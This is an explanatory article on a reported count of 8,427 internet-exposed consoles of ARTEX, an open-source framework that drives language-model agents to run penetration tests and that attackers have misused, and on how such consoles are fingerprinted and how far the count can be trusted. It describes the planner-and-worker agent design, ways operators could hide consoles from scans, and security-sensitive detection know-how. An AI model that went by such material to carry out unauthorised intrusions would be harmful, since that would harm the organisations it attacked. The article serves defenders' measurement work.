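# The count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles after the framework's removal from GitHub

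## What ARTEX is and what was counted

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI language models to run penetration tests, attempts to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Between 1 June and 24 November 2026, researchers found the program's control page at 8,427 internet addresses. At 7,596 of them, about 90 per cent, the page first appeared after 8 October, when the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The figures come from The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (4 December 2026), which reports work by the security company Intezer.

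By then attackers had been using the program for months. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, dates malicious use to August at the latest and lists targets in ten sectors, including finance, government and healthcare. A jump from a few hundred installations to several thousand would therefore matter a good deal to network defenders. But the researchers counted web pages at addresses, and how much that reveals about attacks depends on how ARTEX works and who runs it.

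### How the program works

Security teams use penetration-testing software to probe their own defences before attackers do, as TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) explains. Lazzaroni (2026), in *ARTEX*, defines a penetration tester as someone who looks for weaknesses with the owner's permission. The techniques are much the same without permission, so attackers can usually use the same tools.

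Human testers have traditionally done much of this work by hand. They survey the target's machines, try known weaknesses, and use each result to decide what to try next. ARTEX gives that work to language models. A language model only produces text, so it needs software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which it uses to write the next command. A model working in this loop is an agent. An agent framework is the code that starts agents, connects them to tools and stores what they find. Lazzaroni also distinguishes ARTEX from systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. ARTEX connects models to security tools but does not contain a model.

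According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a report from Cisco's threat research group, a person enters a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents perform the tasks with security tools. The framework stores the machines, weaknesses and progress in a shared graph, which is a set of linked records. Once started, the program needs relatively little human input. People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to an FBI notice of 5 December that ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises.

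The models themselves usually run elsewhere. ARTEX can use Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and also DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, by the FBI's list. (The alert refers to ARTEX's workers as "super intelligence (SI) agents". The phrase is misleading, since the same alert makes clear that they run on these generally available models.)

*ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) describes ARTEX as a program written in Go with an embedded web console. Go programs are normally compiled into a single executable file, and "embedded" means that the console's files are inside the program. Anyone who starts ARTEX on a server therefore also starts a small website there, and this control page is the part of ARTEX that matters for the count.

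That website is the console, the web page from which an operator directs one ARTEX installation. The operator is the person or group running the installation, and may be an attacker, a hired tester, a researcher or a hobbyist. A host is a machine that others can reach at an internet (IP) address. Scanning companies record addresses and seldom know which physical or rented machine is using one, so they usually treat each address as one machine.

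A console counts as exposed if anyone on the public internet can reach it, even if they can't get past its login page. An outside scan will miss consoles that operators have placed behind a firewall or on a private network, so the FBI expects the true number of installations to be significantly higher than any count of exposed ones.

### Why the traces are on the operator's side

A typical ARTEX operation involves at least three computers. The framework and its console run on the operator's server. The language model runs on the machines of the company or reseller that supplies it, unless the operator hosts a model too. The target's computers receive the agents' traffic, such as connection attempts, password guesses, and requests designed to trigger a flaw.

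ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so, as The Hacker News points out, defenders will find no ARTEX program on a victim's machine. Much traditional detection works by recognising a malicious file on the infected machine, and ARTEX itself supplies none. An intrusion may still leave other files behind, though they will not identify ARTEX. Cisco Talos has seen several installations of ARTEX next to tools such as VShell and AdaptixC2, which intruders use to control machines they have already entered, and an operator can connect further tools to the framework.

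The operator's server is easier to spot because the console is a web page, and companies that scan the internet routinely request web pages from very large numbers of addresses and store the replies. Every build of ARTEX also sends browsers the same small icon, so a researcher can find the consoles in the stored replies without contacting any operator.

Some other attack tools can't be counted this way. Hephaestus, another AI framework that Cisco Talos describes, runs from the command line, and its operator controls it through the messaging service Telegram. It has no web console, so a search for consoles would find none however many people were running it. PentAGI, another framework, does have a web interface, and researchers can count it in much the same way as ARTEX. ARTEX is easy to count because of its design, and a high count compared with some other tool may partly reflect that.

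### Release, withdrawal and the copies that remained

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub. The FBI, Cisco Talos and Poireault all say it was released in July 2026, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, says August. The FBI says the project gathered an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended with the removal on 8 October, they began on about 30 July, so the sources may differ by only a few days. The difference doesn't affect the count, because the researchers' data start on 1 June, before either date.

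Autumn-27 writes in Chinese and also maintains ScopeSentry, a program that finds an organisation's machines and scans them for weaknesses. Greig, linking to a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

*‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes the GitHub statement in which the developer explained the withdrawal. Autumn-27 had learned that malicious actors were using ARTEX for cyberattacks, denied any association with those attacks, and called such use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer would make ARTEX closed source and stop updating it. The statement fits Autumn-27's earlier claim that the tool was meant for authorised testing within a defined scope. Greig dates the statement to 8 October and says the developer "eventually" removed the code. The FBI and The Hacker News date the removal itself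 to 8 October, and The Hacker News gives separate figures for before and after that date.

A developer who goes closed source keeps the code private from then on, but this doesn't affect copies other people already have, and by October many people had ARTEX. Anyone with a GitHub account can fork a public project in a few seconds, which makes a copy that they can change and publish separately. If the owner later deletes the original, the forks stay up. After the removal, the FBI found that ARTEX was still available through forks, localised versions and archived copies. In *I’m not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) reports speaking to several people who were still distributing it on GitHub in late November.

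Three of these successors recur in the coverage. One is an English translation, which The Hacker News says appeared on GitHub the same day the original was removed. Another is ScopeWeaver, a renamed fork that Poireault classes as a localised version. It is different from ScopeSentry, the original developer's scanning tool. The third is ARTEX PRO, which The Hacker News lists among the renamed forks, but the FBI and Poireault describe as a commercial version. Both descriptions can be true if someone is selling a modified copy. There are more than three successors, since ReversingLabs, another security company, has analysed 184 operators' builds from 11 different forks, according to The Hacker News.

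The 8,427 covers ARTEX and its descendants together, because the translation and the renamed forks still send out the original icon. A console that first appeared in November may therefore run code that Autumn-27 never saw. The number of forks doesn't show how many consoles exist. The English translation alone had passed 6,900 forks by 24 November, but a fork is only a copy of the code in someone's GitHub account. It becomes a console when somebody installs the program on a server and starts it, and that console is exposed only if the public internet can reach the server. One person can also run ten consoles from a single download.

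### Where the figure comes from

The Hacker News credits the count to "researchers tracking the framework" and links those words to a post on Intezer's website. The researchers counted every exposed ARTEX console in the period's data from Validin, a separate company that crawls the internet and records what servers return. The total therefore omits any console that Validin's crawler never visited, or that went online and offline between two visits.

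The article's byline gives only the outlet's name, not a reporter's. Its link to Intezer contains a tracking tag, text in the web address that lets Intezer's site identify readers who came from The Hacker News. Marketing departments use such tags to measure how well a placement works, and articles that a company has written or paid for often contain them. The tag doesn't prove that Intezer wrote or paid for this article, but it is a reason to read the article as a relay of Intezer's findings and to look elsewhere for an independent check on them.

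Intezer sells security products to the kind of organisation that ARTEX's users attack. Intezer's *Security is in our DNA*, an undated page about the company's own safeguards, names two of its platforms, Intezer Analyze and Intezer Protect. After giving the count, the Hacker News article advises corporate security teams to concentrate on how attackers behave, because lists of known addresses and files go out of date quickly. That may well be good advice, but it also suits a company that sells detection, and a large, fast-growing number makes it more urgent. This doesn't make the count wrong. Anyone with access to the same crawl data and the same icon could repeat it, whereas many figures that security companies publish can't be checked this way.

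Press coverage has not added any such check. ThreatRoundup, for example, attributes both 8,427 and 7,596 to The Hacker News, so its report is not independent evidence. It does note, as the headline does not, that some of the consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, the testers whom organisations employ to attack their own systems. The Hacker News says that "many" do, without estimating a share. It also warns that the researchers counted by IP address, so a console that moves to a new server is counted twice.

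## How a console is recognised from outside

The reliability of the 8,427 count depends on how a crawler records what servers send and how consistently the icon identifies ARTEX and no other software.

### How a crawl works

A crawler is a program that requests pages from servers automatically. It starts with an address and a port, a number up to 65,535 that directs a message to a particular program on the server. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, and browsers try those by default.

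The crawler tries to open a connection. Most addresses don't respond on most ports, and it moves on. If something responds, the crawler requests a page as a browser would. On an encrypted connection, the server first presents a certificate, a file that names the site and the organisation that vouches for it. The server then sends headers, lines of technical information that often include the name of its software, followed by the page itself. The page's code contains a title, which the browser shows in its tab, and usually the location of the icon. The crawler fetches the icon and stores everything with the address, the port and the time.

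Researchers search these stored replies afterwards, sometimes months later, so a count can reach back to 1 June, before the developer had released ARTEX. The crawler was already saving icons from every kind of website, and the researchers only needed to find out later which icon to look for.

No crawler checks every port on every address. The roughly 3.7 billion usable public IPv4 addresses have 65,535 ports each, which makes more than 240 trillion combinations. Crawlers therefore check the popular ports often and the rest seldom or never, so they can miss a console on an unusual port.

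A crawler that knows only a server's address can miss a website that shares that address with others. A web server that hosts fifty sites at one address uses the domain name in each request to decide which site to send. Without a domain name, the crawler gets the server's default page. A crawler that also follows domain names, which it can collect from public records, requests each of the fifty sites by name. Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells access to the results, built its service on scanning addresses and now covers named websites too. Validin started with a history of domain-name records and crawls web servers both by name and by address.

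Scanning by hostname as well as by IP address probably makes little difference for ARTEX. A program that listens on its own port normally sends the same page either way, and The Hacker News reports that about three quarters of the exposed consoles were on port 8787, ARTEX's default. Hostnames help mainly with the remaining quarter, some of which may share a server with other sites.

### From an icon to a fingerprint

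A fingerprint is any feature visible from outside that identifies the software a server is running. The favicon, the small icon in the browser tab, is a good fingerprint because a computer can compare icons exactly.

A crawler receives the icon as a file, perhaps a few thousand bytes long. Comparing whole files across hundreds of millions of replies would be slow, so search services reduce each file to a hash, a short string that a fixed formula calculates from the bytes. Identical files always have the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a 64-character hash whatever the size of the file, and changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different hash. Netlas, which runs a search engine for scan data, publishes a list of ready-made searches, including one that finds Cisco equipment by the SHA-256 hash of its icon.

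To find ARTEX this way, a researcher needs a confirmed copy, such as one installed on their own machine. They calculate the hash of its icon and search for every address that has sent a file with the same hash. They then open some of the stored pages to check whether they look like the ARTEX console, and identify any that don't. If an unrelated website turns up, the icon isn't unique to ARTEX and the search needs a second condition.

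A different icon is very unlikely to share ARTEX's hash by accident. Shodan, another scan search engine, uses a short hash with about 4.3 billion possible values. If its records held ten million different icons, the expected number of accidental matches would be ten million divided by 4.3 billion, or about 0.002. With SHA-256, the chance is effectively zero. False matches more often occur because unrelated software uses the same icon file.

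The ARTEX console is a Next.js site, according to Poireault. Next.js is a popular toolkit for building web pages, and each new project comes with a default icon. If the developer had left that icon in place, a search for it would have returned a vast number of unrelated websites. The results rule out the default icon, because The Hacker News reports fewer than ten new addresses a week in August.

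The forks probably share ARTEX's icon because it is built into the executable file. Changing the icon requires rebuilding the program from its source code, and people who do that have little reason to change it. The claim that every build has the same icon can only cover builds that researchers have found. A search by icon misses any console with a different icon, so the claim needs evidence from consoles that researchers found in some other way.

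### An example with five servers

Suppose a crawler has stored replies from five servers, and the ARTEX icon has the hash 3f9a. The servers and the shortened hashes are invented.

| Server | Icon hash | Port | Page title | Really ARTEX? | Found by icon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original build | 3f9a | 8787 | ARTEX | Yes | Yes |
| Renamed fork | 3f9a | 443 | ScopeWeaver | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe site | 3f9a | 443 | Family Recipes | No | Yes |
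| Disguised console | c21e | 8787 | Ops Panel | Yes | No |
| Statistics server | 77b0 | 8787 | RStudio Sign In | No | No |

The icon search finds three servers, and three of the five do run ARTEX, but the total is right only because two errors cancel out. The search includes a recipe site whose owner copied the icon (a false match) and overlooks the disguised console (a miss). A correct total therefore doesn't prove that the list is correct, and defenders who blocked all three addresses would block the recipe site.

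Statisticians describe the two kinds of error with precision, the share of results that are genuine, and recall, the share of genuine consoles that the search finds. Both are two out of three in the example. The true number of consoles equals the count multiplied by precision and divided by recall, which again gives three.

Checking the results by hand would remove the recipe site and leave a count of two. The list would be more accurate, but the total would now be too low, because a manual check can't find a console that the search missed.

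Among these five servers, a search for port 8787 finds the original build, the disguised console and the statistics server, giving one false match and one miss. A search for "ARTEX" in the title finds only the original build, as does a search requiring both the icon and the port, so each has two misses and no false matches. A search accepting either the icon or the port finds all five servers, with no misses and two false matches.

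### Icon, port and title as evidence

Port 8787 alone is weak evidence of an ARTEX console. It is also the default port for RStudio Server, a tool for statistical work, and for the monitoring page of Dask, a library for processing large amounts of data. An operator can also easily serve the console on a different port, for instance by putting a web server in front of ARTEX that accepts requests on port 443 and forwards them.

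The port is much more useful when combined with the icon. An unrelated website might copy ARTEX's icon, but it would have no particular reason to use ARTEX's port as well. Three quarters of the 8,427 addresses, or about 6,300, have both features, and the other 2,100 or so have the icon on a different port. Even if all 2,100 were false matches, which is very unlikely, more than 6,000 addresses would remain.

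A page title is easy to search for because it is plain text. Cisco Talos reported more than 700 reachable PentAGI instances and linked that figure to a Censys search for pages with "PentAGI" in the title. Because the word is invented, few unrelated pages are likely to match, although the search could pick up a tutorial about the program. A search for "Artex" is more likely to return unrelated pages because Artex is a well-known brand of textured ceiling coating in Britain, and a plasterer's website may well have the word in its title.

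The title is also the first thing someone who forks the code is likely to change. Alum (2026), in *Artex AI attack consoles*, reports that Censys saw consoles under altered names such as "ARTEX MX". A search for "ARTEX" would still find that one, but it would miss a console titled only "ScopeWeaver". Some consoles apparently have no usable title, since The Hacker News's breakdown by interface language covers only those "with a readable title". An icon search can find both the renamed and the untitled consoles.

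Searching by certificate finds the fewest consoles. According to Alum, Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found about 1,300 consoles by title but only 19 by searching for certificates with "ARTEX" as the issuer. A server has such a certificate only if someone has set up encryption in one particular way, and most operators evidently haven't. A match is strong evidence that a single server is a console, but a count based on certificates would have missed almost all of them.

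Researchers often combine features so that one makes up for the weakness of another. *awesome censys queries*, a community collection of searches, includes one for ntopng, a program that monitors network traffic. The search matches the title "Welcome to ntopng" alone, but matches the vaguer "Global Traffic Statistics" only if the same service also sends a header that names ntop. Both must come from the same service because one machine can run several programs, and a title from one together with a header from another would prove nothing. The collection finds Mythic, a tool for controlling machines after a break-in, by requiring a port and a certificate on the same service.

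Censys' *AdaptixC2* applies the idea to a similar tool, which Cisco Talos has seen on servers that also run ARTEX. Censys relies on two independent signals, both visible without a login. One is a pair of headers with the product's name and version, which an unmodified AdaptixC2 server sends with its "page not found" message, so a request for almost any made-up page will reveal them. Both signals come from the default settings, so an operator can remove them by editing those settings. An operator can also change the ARTEX icon, but that takes more work.

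Censys' count of ARTEX consoles also used two features, the page title and Next.js assets, which are the scripts and style files that a Next.js site loads. Requiring the assets excludes a plasterer's website that matches on title, unless that site also uses Next.js. It cannot recover consoles whose title has been changed, because the title condition has already excluded them.

Two fingerprints can also help estimate how many consoles a search misses. Suppose an icon search finds 800 consoles, a title search finds 500, and 450 appear in both lists. The icon search has found 90 per cent of the consoles in the title list. If it finds the same share of all consoles, the true total is 800 divided by 0.9, or about 890. This estimate assumes that the two searches miss consoles independently. But an operator who changes the title to hide a console will probably change the icon too, and neither search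 will find it, so the real total would be higher than the estimate.

### Cases that mislead the search

An icon search misses consoles whose operators have replaced the icon, which lowers the count. If the search uses an exact hash, it also misses resized or recompressed copies of the original. Netlas also offers searches by perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking pictures similar hashes. These searches can find slightly altered icons but not completely new ones, and they will also return some unrelated icons that look alike. Now that the method is public, more operators may replace the icon, and a later count could fall even if no consoles have gone offline.

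ARTEX's own login page has the icon, so a password alone doesn't hide a console, and being counted doesn't show whether a stranger could get in. TechCrunch reported more than 800 deployments that anyone could reach without a password, but Alum points out that Censys had made a narrower claim and didn't describe a way around the login or a default password.

Login proxies lower the count overall. A login proxy is a separate program that sits in front of the console and requires a password before it passes anything on. The crawler then usually receives the proxy's page and icon, so the console is not counted. Occasionally a proxy lets icons through without a password, and the console stays visible.

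A console behind a firewall or on a private network isn't exposed, so the count correctly excludes it. However, scanning companies work from address ranges that outsiders can learn, and some server owners block those ranges while leaving the server open to everyone else. The count misses any console behind such a block, even though it is exposed.

Honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract and observe attackers or scanners, push the count up. A decoy that imitates ARTEX has to send the right icon, or people searching for ARTEX won't find it. Some decoys imitate dozens of products at once, and some network devices reply on every port whether or not a program is running there. Researchers can remove many of these by excluding any host that appears to run an implausible number of programs.

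That filter can also exclude real operators, because they too run several tools on one machine. Censys found CyberStrikeAI, another AI attack framework, on 70 of the hosts that had an ARTEX console, and Poireault quotes Censys researcher Silas Cutler as saying that operators "appear to be using multiple agent frameworks side by side". That reading is reasonable, but a decoy that imitated both frameworks would look the same in search results, and telling the two apart requires checking how each server behaves.

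Unlike a decoy, a researcher's genuine installation of ARTEX is a correct match. It misleads only readers who assume every console belongs to an attacker.

Unrelated programs that reuse the icon also inflate the count. A developer might borrow only the icon, or build a harmless tool from ARTEX's web pages and never replace it. Reuse of the pages becomes more likely as more people copy the code. It also raises a question of definition, because a program that keeps ARTEX's pages but has no attack agents behind them is hardly an ARTEX console.

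Alum treats every published count as a floor because renamed consoles escape the searches. But decoys and false matches can also make a count too high, so the direction of the overall error depends on whether the searches miss more consoles than they wrongly include. Under the formula from the five-server example, a count of 8,427 with 95 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall would mean about 10,000 real consoles. With 80 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall, it would mean about 7,100. These percentages are invented, and real ones would have to come from checks on the results.

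### What the counters report about their checks

The Hacker News explains the icon and default port behind Intezer's figure and gives its caveats about moved consoles and researchers, but it doesn't mention a check for false matches or an attempt to remove honeypots. The port and the timing both provide some indirect reassurance. If an older, unrelated program used the same icon, its servers would already have been online in June, and the search would have counted most of them in the first weeks. But only 831 of the 8,427 addresses appeared before the removal on 8 October. Long-standing false matches can therefore hardly make up more than a tenth of the total, unless the unrelated program also began to spread suddenly in October. The timing can't rule out decoys that people set up in the autumn, when ARTEX was in the news.

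Censys's known safeguard against false matches is the combination of title and Next.js assets. Poireault's article on the count doesn't mention manual checks or a honeypot filter. Censys also compared the servers' configurations and found that about 650 of its 1,465 hosts were in two blocks of identically configured machines. According to Alum, its researchers took this as a sign that someone had used a template to set up many servers. The comparison helps to separate the number of servers from the number of distinct deployments, but it doesn't test for false matches, since identical servers can all be genuine and a large set of decoys might look just as uniform.

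The opening summary of *Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the security company Check Point, gives totals but not the fingerprint used to find consoles or any checks on the matches. It separates the systems that had hosted ARTEX from the smaller number that were live and publicly accessible at the time. Check Point also saw inside attackers' consoles and observed how the attackers were using agents. This is much better evidence than a matching icon, because a decoy or a site that had copied the icon would have no real operations to observe, but it confirms only the consoles that the researchers saw from inside.

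A small manual check would settle much of the doubt about unrelated software. A researcher could draw 200 of the 8,427 addresses at random and examine the stored page from each. If all 200 were ARTEX, then by a standard rule of thumb the false-match rate would be below about 1.5 per cent (3 in 200), with 95 per cent confidence. The whole count would then contain at most about 126 false matches. The check would not detect a good honeypot, because its stored page would look exactly like a real console's.

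## What the figure of 8,427 measures

The researchers counted internet addresses. Most people who read the figure want to know how many copies of the program were running, how many people were running them, or how many organisations those people attacked. Even if all 8,427 matches were genuine ARTEX consoles, any of these numbers could be far from the number of addresses.

### Addresses, installations, operators and attacks

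An installation is a working copy of ARTEX together with its stored records. It usually has one address at a time, but the address can change. If an operator moves the program and its records to a new server, a crawler may have found the same installation at two addresses. A count by address can also miss installations, because one server can run several copies of ARTEX on different ports but is counted only once.

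The number of operators is even harder to work out from addresses, because one person can start dozens of servers from a saved template in a few minutes, and several people can share a machine. The number of attacks has no fixed relation to the number of addresses, servers or operators. Someone may install ARTEX and never give it a target, or use a single console against hundreds of organisations.

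Four invented cases show how far the numbers can diverge:

| Case | Addresses | Installations | Operators | Organisations attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student tries ARTEX at home for ten days, and the internet provider changes the address daily | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An intruder moves an installation to a new server three times | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Three people share a rented machine, each with a console on a different port | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
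| A group starts 40 servers from one template to attack a single bank | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 6 | 9 |

A crawler that found every console in the table would record 55 addresses, although there are six operators. No standard conversion would correct the count, because the student has ten addresses for one installation and the shared machine has one address for three. The right conversion depends on how common each case is, which nobody can learn from a list of addresses alone.

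The last case may resemble the two blocks of identical machines that Alum describes in Censys's data. Together the blocks contain about 650 of the 1,465 hosts. If each block had a single operator and every other host had its own, there would be about 817 operators. But each block could also have many operators, because hosting companies sell servers with software already installed, and hundreds of unconnected customers who chose the same package would have identical machines.

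A lot of harm can come from a single address. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked attacks on South Korea's financial industry in September to a hacker who used an ARTEX installation. Censys's data showed this installation had been exposed to the internet. It would add one to a count by address, the same as the student's console on any one day.

Victims see different addresses from those in the count. According to The Hacker News, ReversingLabs found agents that replaced blocked addresses within minutes. An operator can do this by routing traffic through other machines while the console keeps its address. Those machines have no console, so the 8,427 doesn't include them, and one address in the count may correspond to many in victims' logs.

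### The six-month total and the number online at once

The figure of 8,427 is a cumulative count. It includes every address where the crawler found a console during the period, even if the console was gone a day later. A snapshot count would include only the consoles online at one time.

A cumulative count can never fall. Suppose 100 people install ARTEX every week and delete it a week later. The snapshot count is always about 100, but after ten weeks the cumulative count is 1,000. Someone who saw only the cumulative count might conclude that use had grown tenfold when it hadn't changed.

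The Hacker News reports that about 4,200 consoles were online in the final week of the data, in late November. That is about half of the 8,427 addresses counted, and the consoles at the rest had already disappeared.

The 4,200 is also a cumulative count over one week, so it can include consoles that were never online at the same time. The published totals allow a rough correction. By the start of the final week, consoles had disappeared from about 4,230 addresses. Nearly all of these disappearances must have happened after 8 October, because only 831 addresses had ever had a console before then. The rate was therefore roughly 600 to 740 a week. If it stayed the same in the final week, about 3,500 consoles were online at the end of that week.

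A cumulative count also includes a larger share of short-lived consoles than a count of those online on a single day. If one console runs for ten days while ten others run for one day each, one after another, the cumulative count is 11, but only two consoles are online on any given day. The long-running console is one of 11 in the first count and one of two in the second. Similarly, people who tried ARTEX briefly make up a larger share of the 8,427 than of the 4,200.

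Which figure to use depends on the question. A company searching its old records for contact with ARTEX servers needs the cumulative list, because a console that disappeared in October could have been used against the company in September. The cumulative count is also the better rough guide to how widely people have tried the program. The snapshot is the right figure for how many consoles operators could use today, or how many servers hosting companies would have to deal with.

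On 5 November, Check Point reported 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608, or 63 per cent, were live and publicly accessible. This share is higher than Intezer's 50 per cent, as one would expect at an earlier date, when most consoles were only a few weeks old and had had less time to disappear. The two companies may also have defined "live" differently, so the gap is weak evidence that consoles were disappearing faster by late November.

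*Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, found about 4,200 exposed instances worldwide. That total covers AI hacking tools as a group, so it doesn't confirm Intezer's figure for ARTEX alone.

### How long consoles stayed reachable

The median console stayed reachable for 8 days, according to The Hacker News, and 1,458 stayed up for 30 days or more. That suggests only about 17 per cent of the 8,427 consoles lasted a month.

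That percentage is too low, because many of the consoles were too new to have lasted a month. If two operators start consoles on 1 November and 20 November and keep them running for a year, the researchers record lifespans of only 23 days and 4 days, because the data end on 24 November. Neither console is among the 1,458, although both ran for more than a month.

No console that first appeared after 25 October could reach 30 days by 24 November. More than half of the 8,427 addresses probably first appeared after that date. A fair calculation leaves them out and counts how many of the earlier consoles lasted 30 days.

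The earlier group consists of the 831 consoles from before the removal and those that first appeared in the 17 days from 8 to 25 October. The Hacker News reports 900 to 1,300 new consoles per week after the removal, which comes to about 2,190 to 3,160 over the 17 days. With the 831, about 3,000 to 4,000 consoles could have lasted 30 days.

| New consoles a week, 8 to 25 October | New consoles in those 17 days | Total that could have reached 30 days | Share that did |
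|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2,190 | 3,020 | 48% |
| 1,130 | 2,750 | 3,580 | 41% |
| 1,300 | 3,160 | 3,990 | 37% |

The middle row uses the average rate for the whole period after the removal (7,596 consoles in 47 days). So an estimated 37 to 48 per cent of the consoles that could have lasted a month did so, more than twice the share calculated from the raw figures. The estimate is based on rounded figures in a news article, and Intezer has not published it as a finding. Weekly counts of new consoles would make it more precise, and the share could be calculated directly from the first and last dates for each console.

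The estimated survival rate of 37 to 48 per cent is an average over consoles installed before the removal and those installed later. People who installed ARTEX before the removal may have been more committed. If all 831 of the earlier consoles lasted 30 days, only 627 of those that appeared from 8 to 25 October did, and the survival rate for that later group would be 20 to 29 per cent. This extreme case is unlikely, but the possible difference between the groups means that 37 to 48 per cent shouldn't be applied to the November arrivals without further evidence.

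The median needs the same correction. About 1,030 to 1,490 consoles, at the reported rates, first appeared after 16 November and so could not reach 8 days before the data ended. Without them, 57 to 61 per cent of consoles lasted at least 8 days. If the typical lifespan didn't change much during the period, the true median is more than 8 days. It is also less than 30 days, because fewer than half of the consoles lasted that long.

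The crawler's schedule also makes recorded lifespans too short. If the crawler visits a server every four days, a console can be online for almost four days before the first sighting and almost four more after the last. A console seen only once has a recorded lifespan of a day at most, even if it ran for most of a week. A recorded lifespan can be too long if a console goes offline and later returns, and the researchers measure from the first sighting to the last without subtracting the gap.

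A short lifespan also doesn't show that the operator stopped using ARTEX. Many people probably did try it for a few days and then delete it, since rented servers often cost only a few cents an hour. But a console also disappears from the data when its operator puts it behind a firewall, where it may still be running. And when an operator moves a console to another server, the old address's recorded lifespan ends even though the installation continues. An installation that ran for 40 days and moved every ten would appear as four addresses with ten-day lifespans, adding four to the 8,427 and nothing to the 1,458.

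### A botnet that researchers counted both ways

Researchers can seldom check a count of addresses against a count of machines, but they once did so with a botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers took over Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and credit card details. The infected computers found their controller by looking up domain names that they calculated from the date. The researchers worked out the calculation and registered some of the names before the criminals did, so for ten days in early 2009 the infected computers reported to the researchers' server instead.

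Each report included an identifier that Torpig calculated from the computer's hard disk. The identifier stayed the same when the computer's address changed, so the researchers could recognise a computer they had already counted. Some computers shared an identifier, and the researchers separated them by comparing details such as the operating system version. They counted 182,800 infected machines. During the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, or 6.83 per machine.

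The error depended heavily on the length of the period. Within a single hour, the number of machines was only 1.3 per cent below the number of addresses. Within a day, the two numbers differed by 36.5 per cent. More than three quarters of the machines that the researchers saw over ten days appeared in the first 48 hours, and few new ones appeared after that. But new addresses kept appearing at a steady rate because known machines kept changing address. This is a good reason to trust a count of addresses over a short period more than one over several months.

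Stone-Gross and colleagues distinguish between a botnet's footprint, all the machines it has infected over time, and its live population, the machines in contact with the controller at once. In the botnet they studied, the live population was about 49,000, roughly a quarter of the footprint. The cumulative count would therefore have been much larger than the snapshot even if every machine had been identified perfectly. The 8,427 has the same problem because it covers nearly six months, and it has the further problem that the researchers had only addresses to tell consoles apart.

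The figure of 6.83 should not be used to convert 8,427 into an estimate of about 1,230 ARTEX installations. Most of Torpig's victims were on home or office connections, where addresses change for reasons that seldom apply to servers. An internet provider lends each customer an address from a pool for a limited time, and may assign a different one when that time runs out or the customer restarts the router. One infected machine changed address 694 times in ten days. Home users rarely notice these changes, because their computers start the connections and nobody needs to find them from outside.

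The number of addresses per machine varied widely even within Torpig, depending on the type of connection, with 13 on dial-up lines, 7 on cable or DSL, and 2.4 on corporate networks. It also varied by country, with 13.4 in Germany and 2.9 in the United States. Italy and Germany seemed to have the most infections when counted by address, although the United States had the most infected machines.

A rented server normally keeps the same address for as long as the customer rents it, so that other computers can find it. Some cloud companies assign a new address when a customer stops and restarts a server, unless the customer has reserved the old one. Otherwise, a console's address changes mainly when its operator rents a different server.

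ARTEX consoles are probably on rented servers much more often than Torpig was. Alum describes many of the hosts that Censys found as rented hosting. The data are also likely to include few home computers, because a crawler has to connect to the console from outside, and most home routers block that unless the owner changes a setting. The student in the table would have had to change it before a crawler could find the console. Computers infected with Torpig contacted the researchers themselves, and home routers allow outgoing connections.

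Counting addresses can also produce an undercount. In one group of Torpig-infected machines on private networks, 9,336 machines shared 2,753 public addresses, so a count by address would have found fewer than a third of them. Machines in an office with one internet connection commonly share an address this way. Rented servers mostly have their own public addresses, but a company running several copies of ARTEX behind one address could still be undercounted.

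### How much double counting could matter

Consoles are counted again in the 8,427 each time they move, so one that moves five times is counted six times. The Hacker News doesn't estimate how often consoles moved.

The effect depends on the average number of moves. If one installation in ten had moved once, the 8,427 addresses would represent about 7,660 installations. If one in four had, they would represent about 6,740, and if every installation had moved once, about 4,210.

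The real number is unlikely to be much below that last figure, because about 4,200 addresses had a console in the final week. A console would appear at two addresses in that week only if it moved during the week or had two addresses at once. Both probably happened, but they should be uncommon on rented servers. Double counting can therefore have at most roughly doubled the cumulative figure, or slightly more than doubled it if many consoles moved in the final week. A ratio of almost seven, like Torpig's, would be possible only if consoles were changing address every day or two.

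Even an overcount by a factor of two is hard to believe. Almost every address that dropped out of the data would have to be an earlier address of a console still running in late November, and hardly anyone could have installed ARTEX, lost interest and deleted it. Since the program was free and in the news, a good many people surely did. A figure of 6,000 to 8,000 installations seems more plausible than 4,200, although the published data can't confirm it.

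Researchers with the full crawl data could make a first estimate of how often consoles move. Some operators give their console a domain name and point that name at the new address when they move it. If Validin's records show the same name and console at one address and later at another, both addresses very likely belonged to one installation. An encryption certificate that reappeared on a new server would be similar evidence. Neither method would work for consoles that had neither a domain name nor encryption, so the estimate would be based on the others.

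Server moves inflate the cumulative count much more than the weekly snapshot. An operator who has used six servers in turn adds six to the cumulative count but usually only one to the number online in a given week. The final-week figure of 4,200 is therefore the safer starting point for estimating how many installations existed at once.

### Consoles that belong to researchers and testers

The Hacker News attributes "many" of the 8,427 consoles to researchers and red teams, so any estimate of the number of attackers based on that figure should also exclude those consoles. InternetUA reports that Silas Cutler of Censys similarly said authorised testers use many of the installations his company found.

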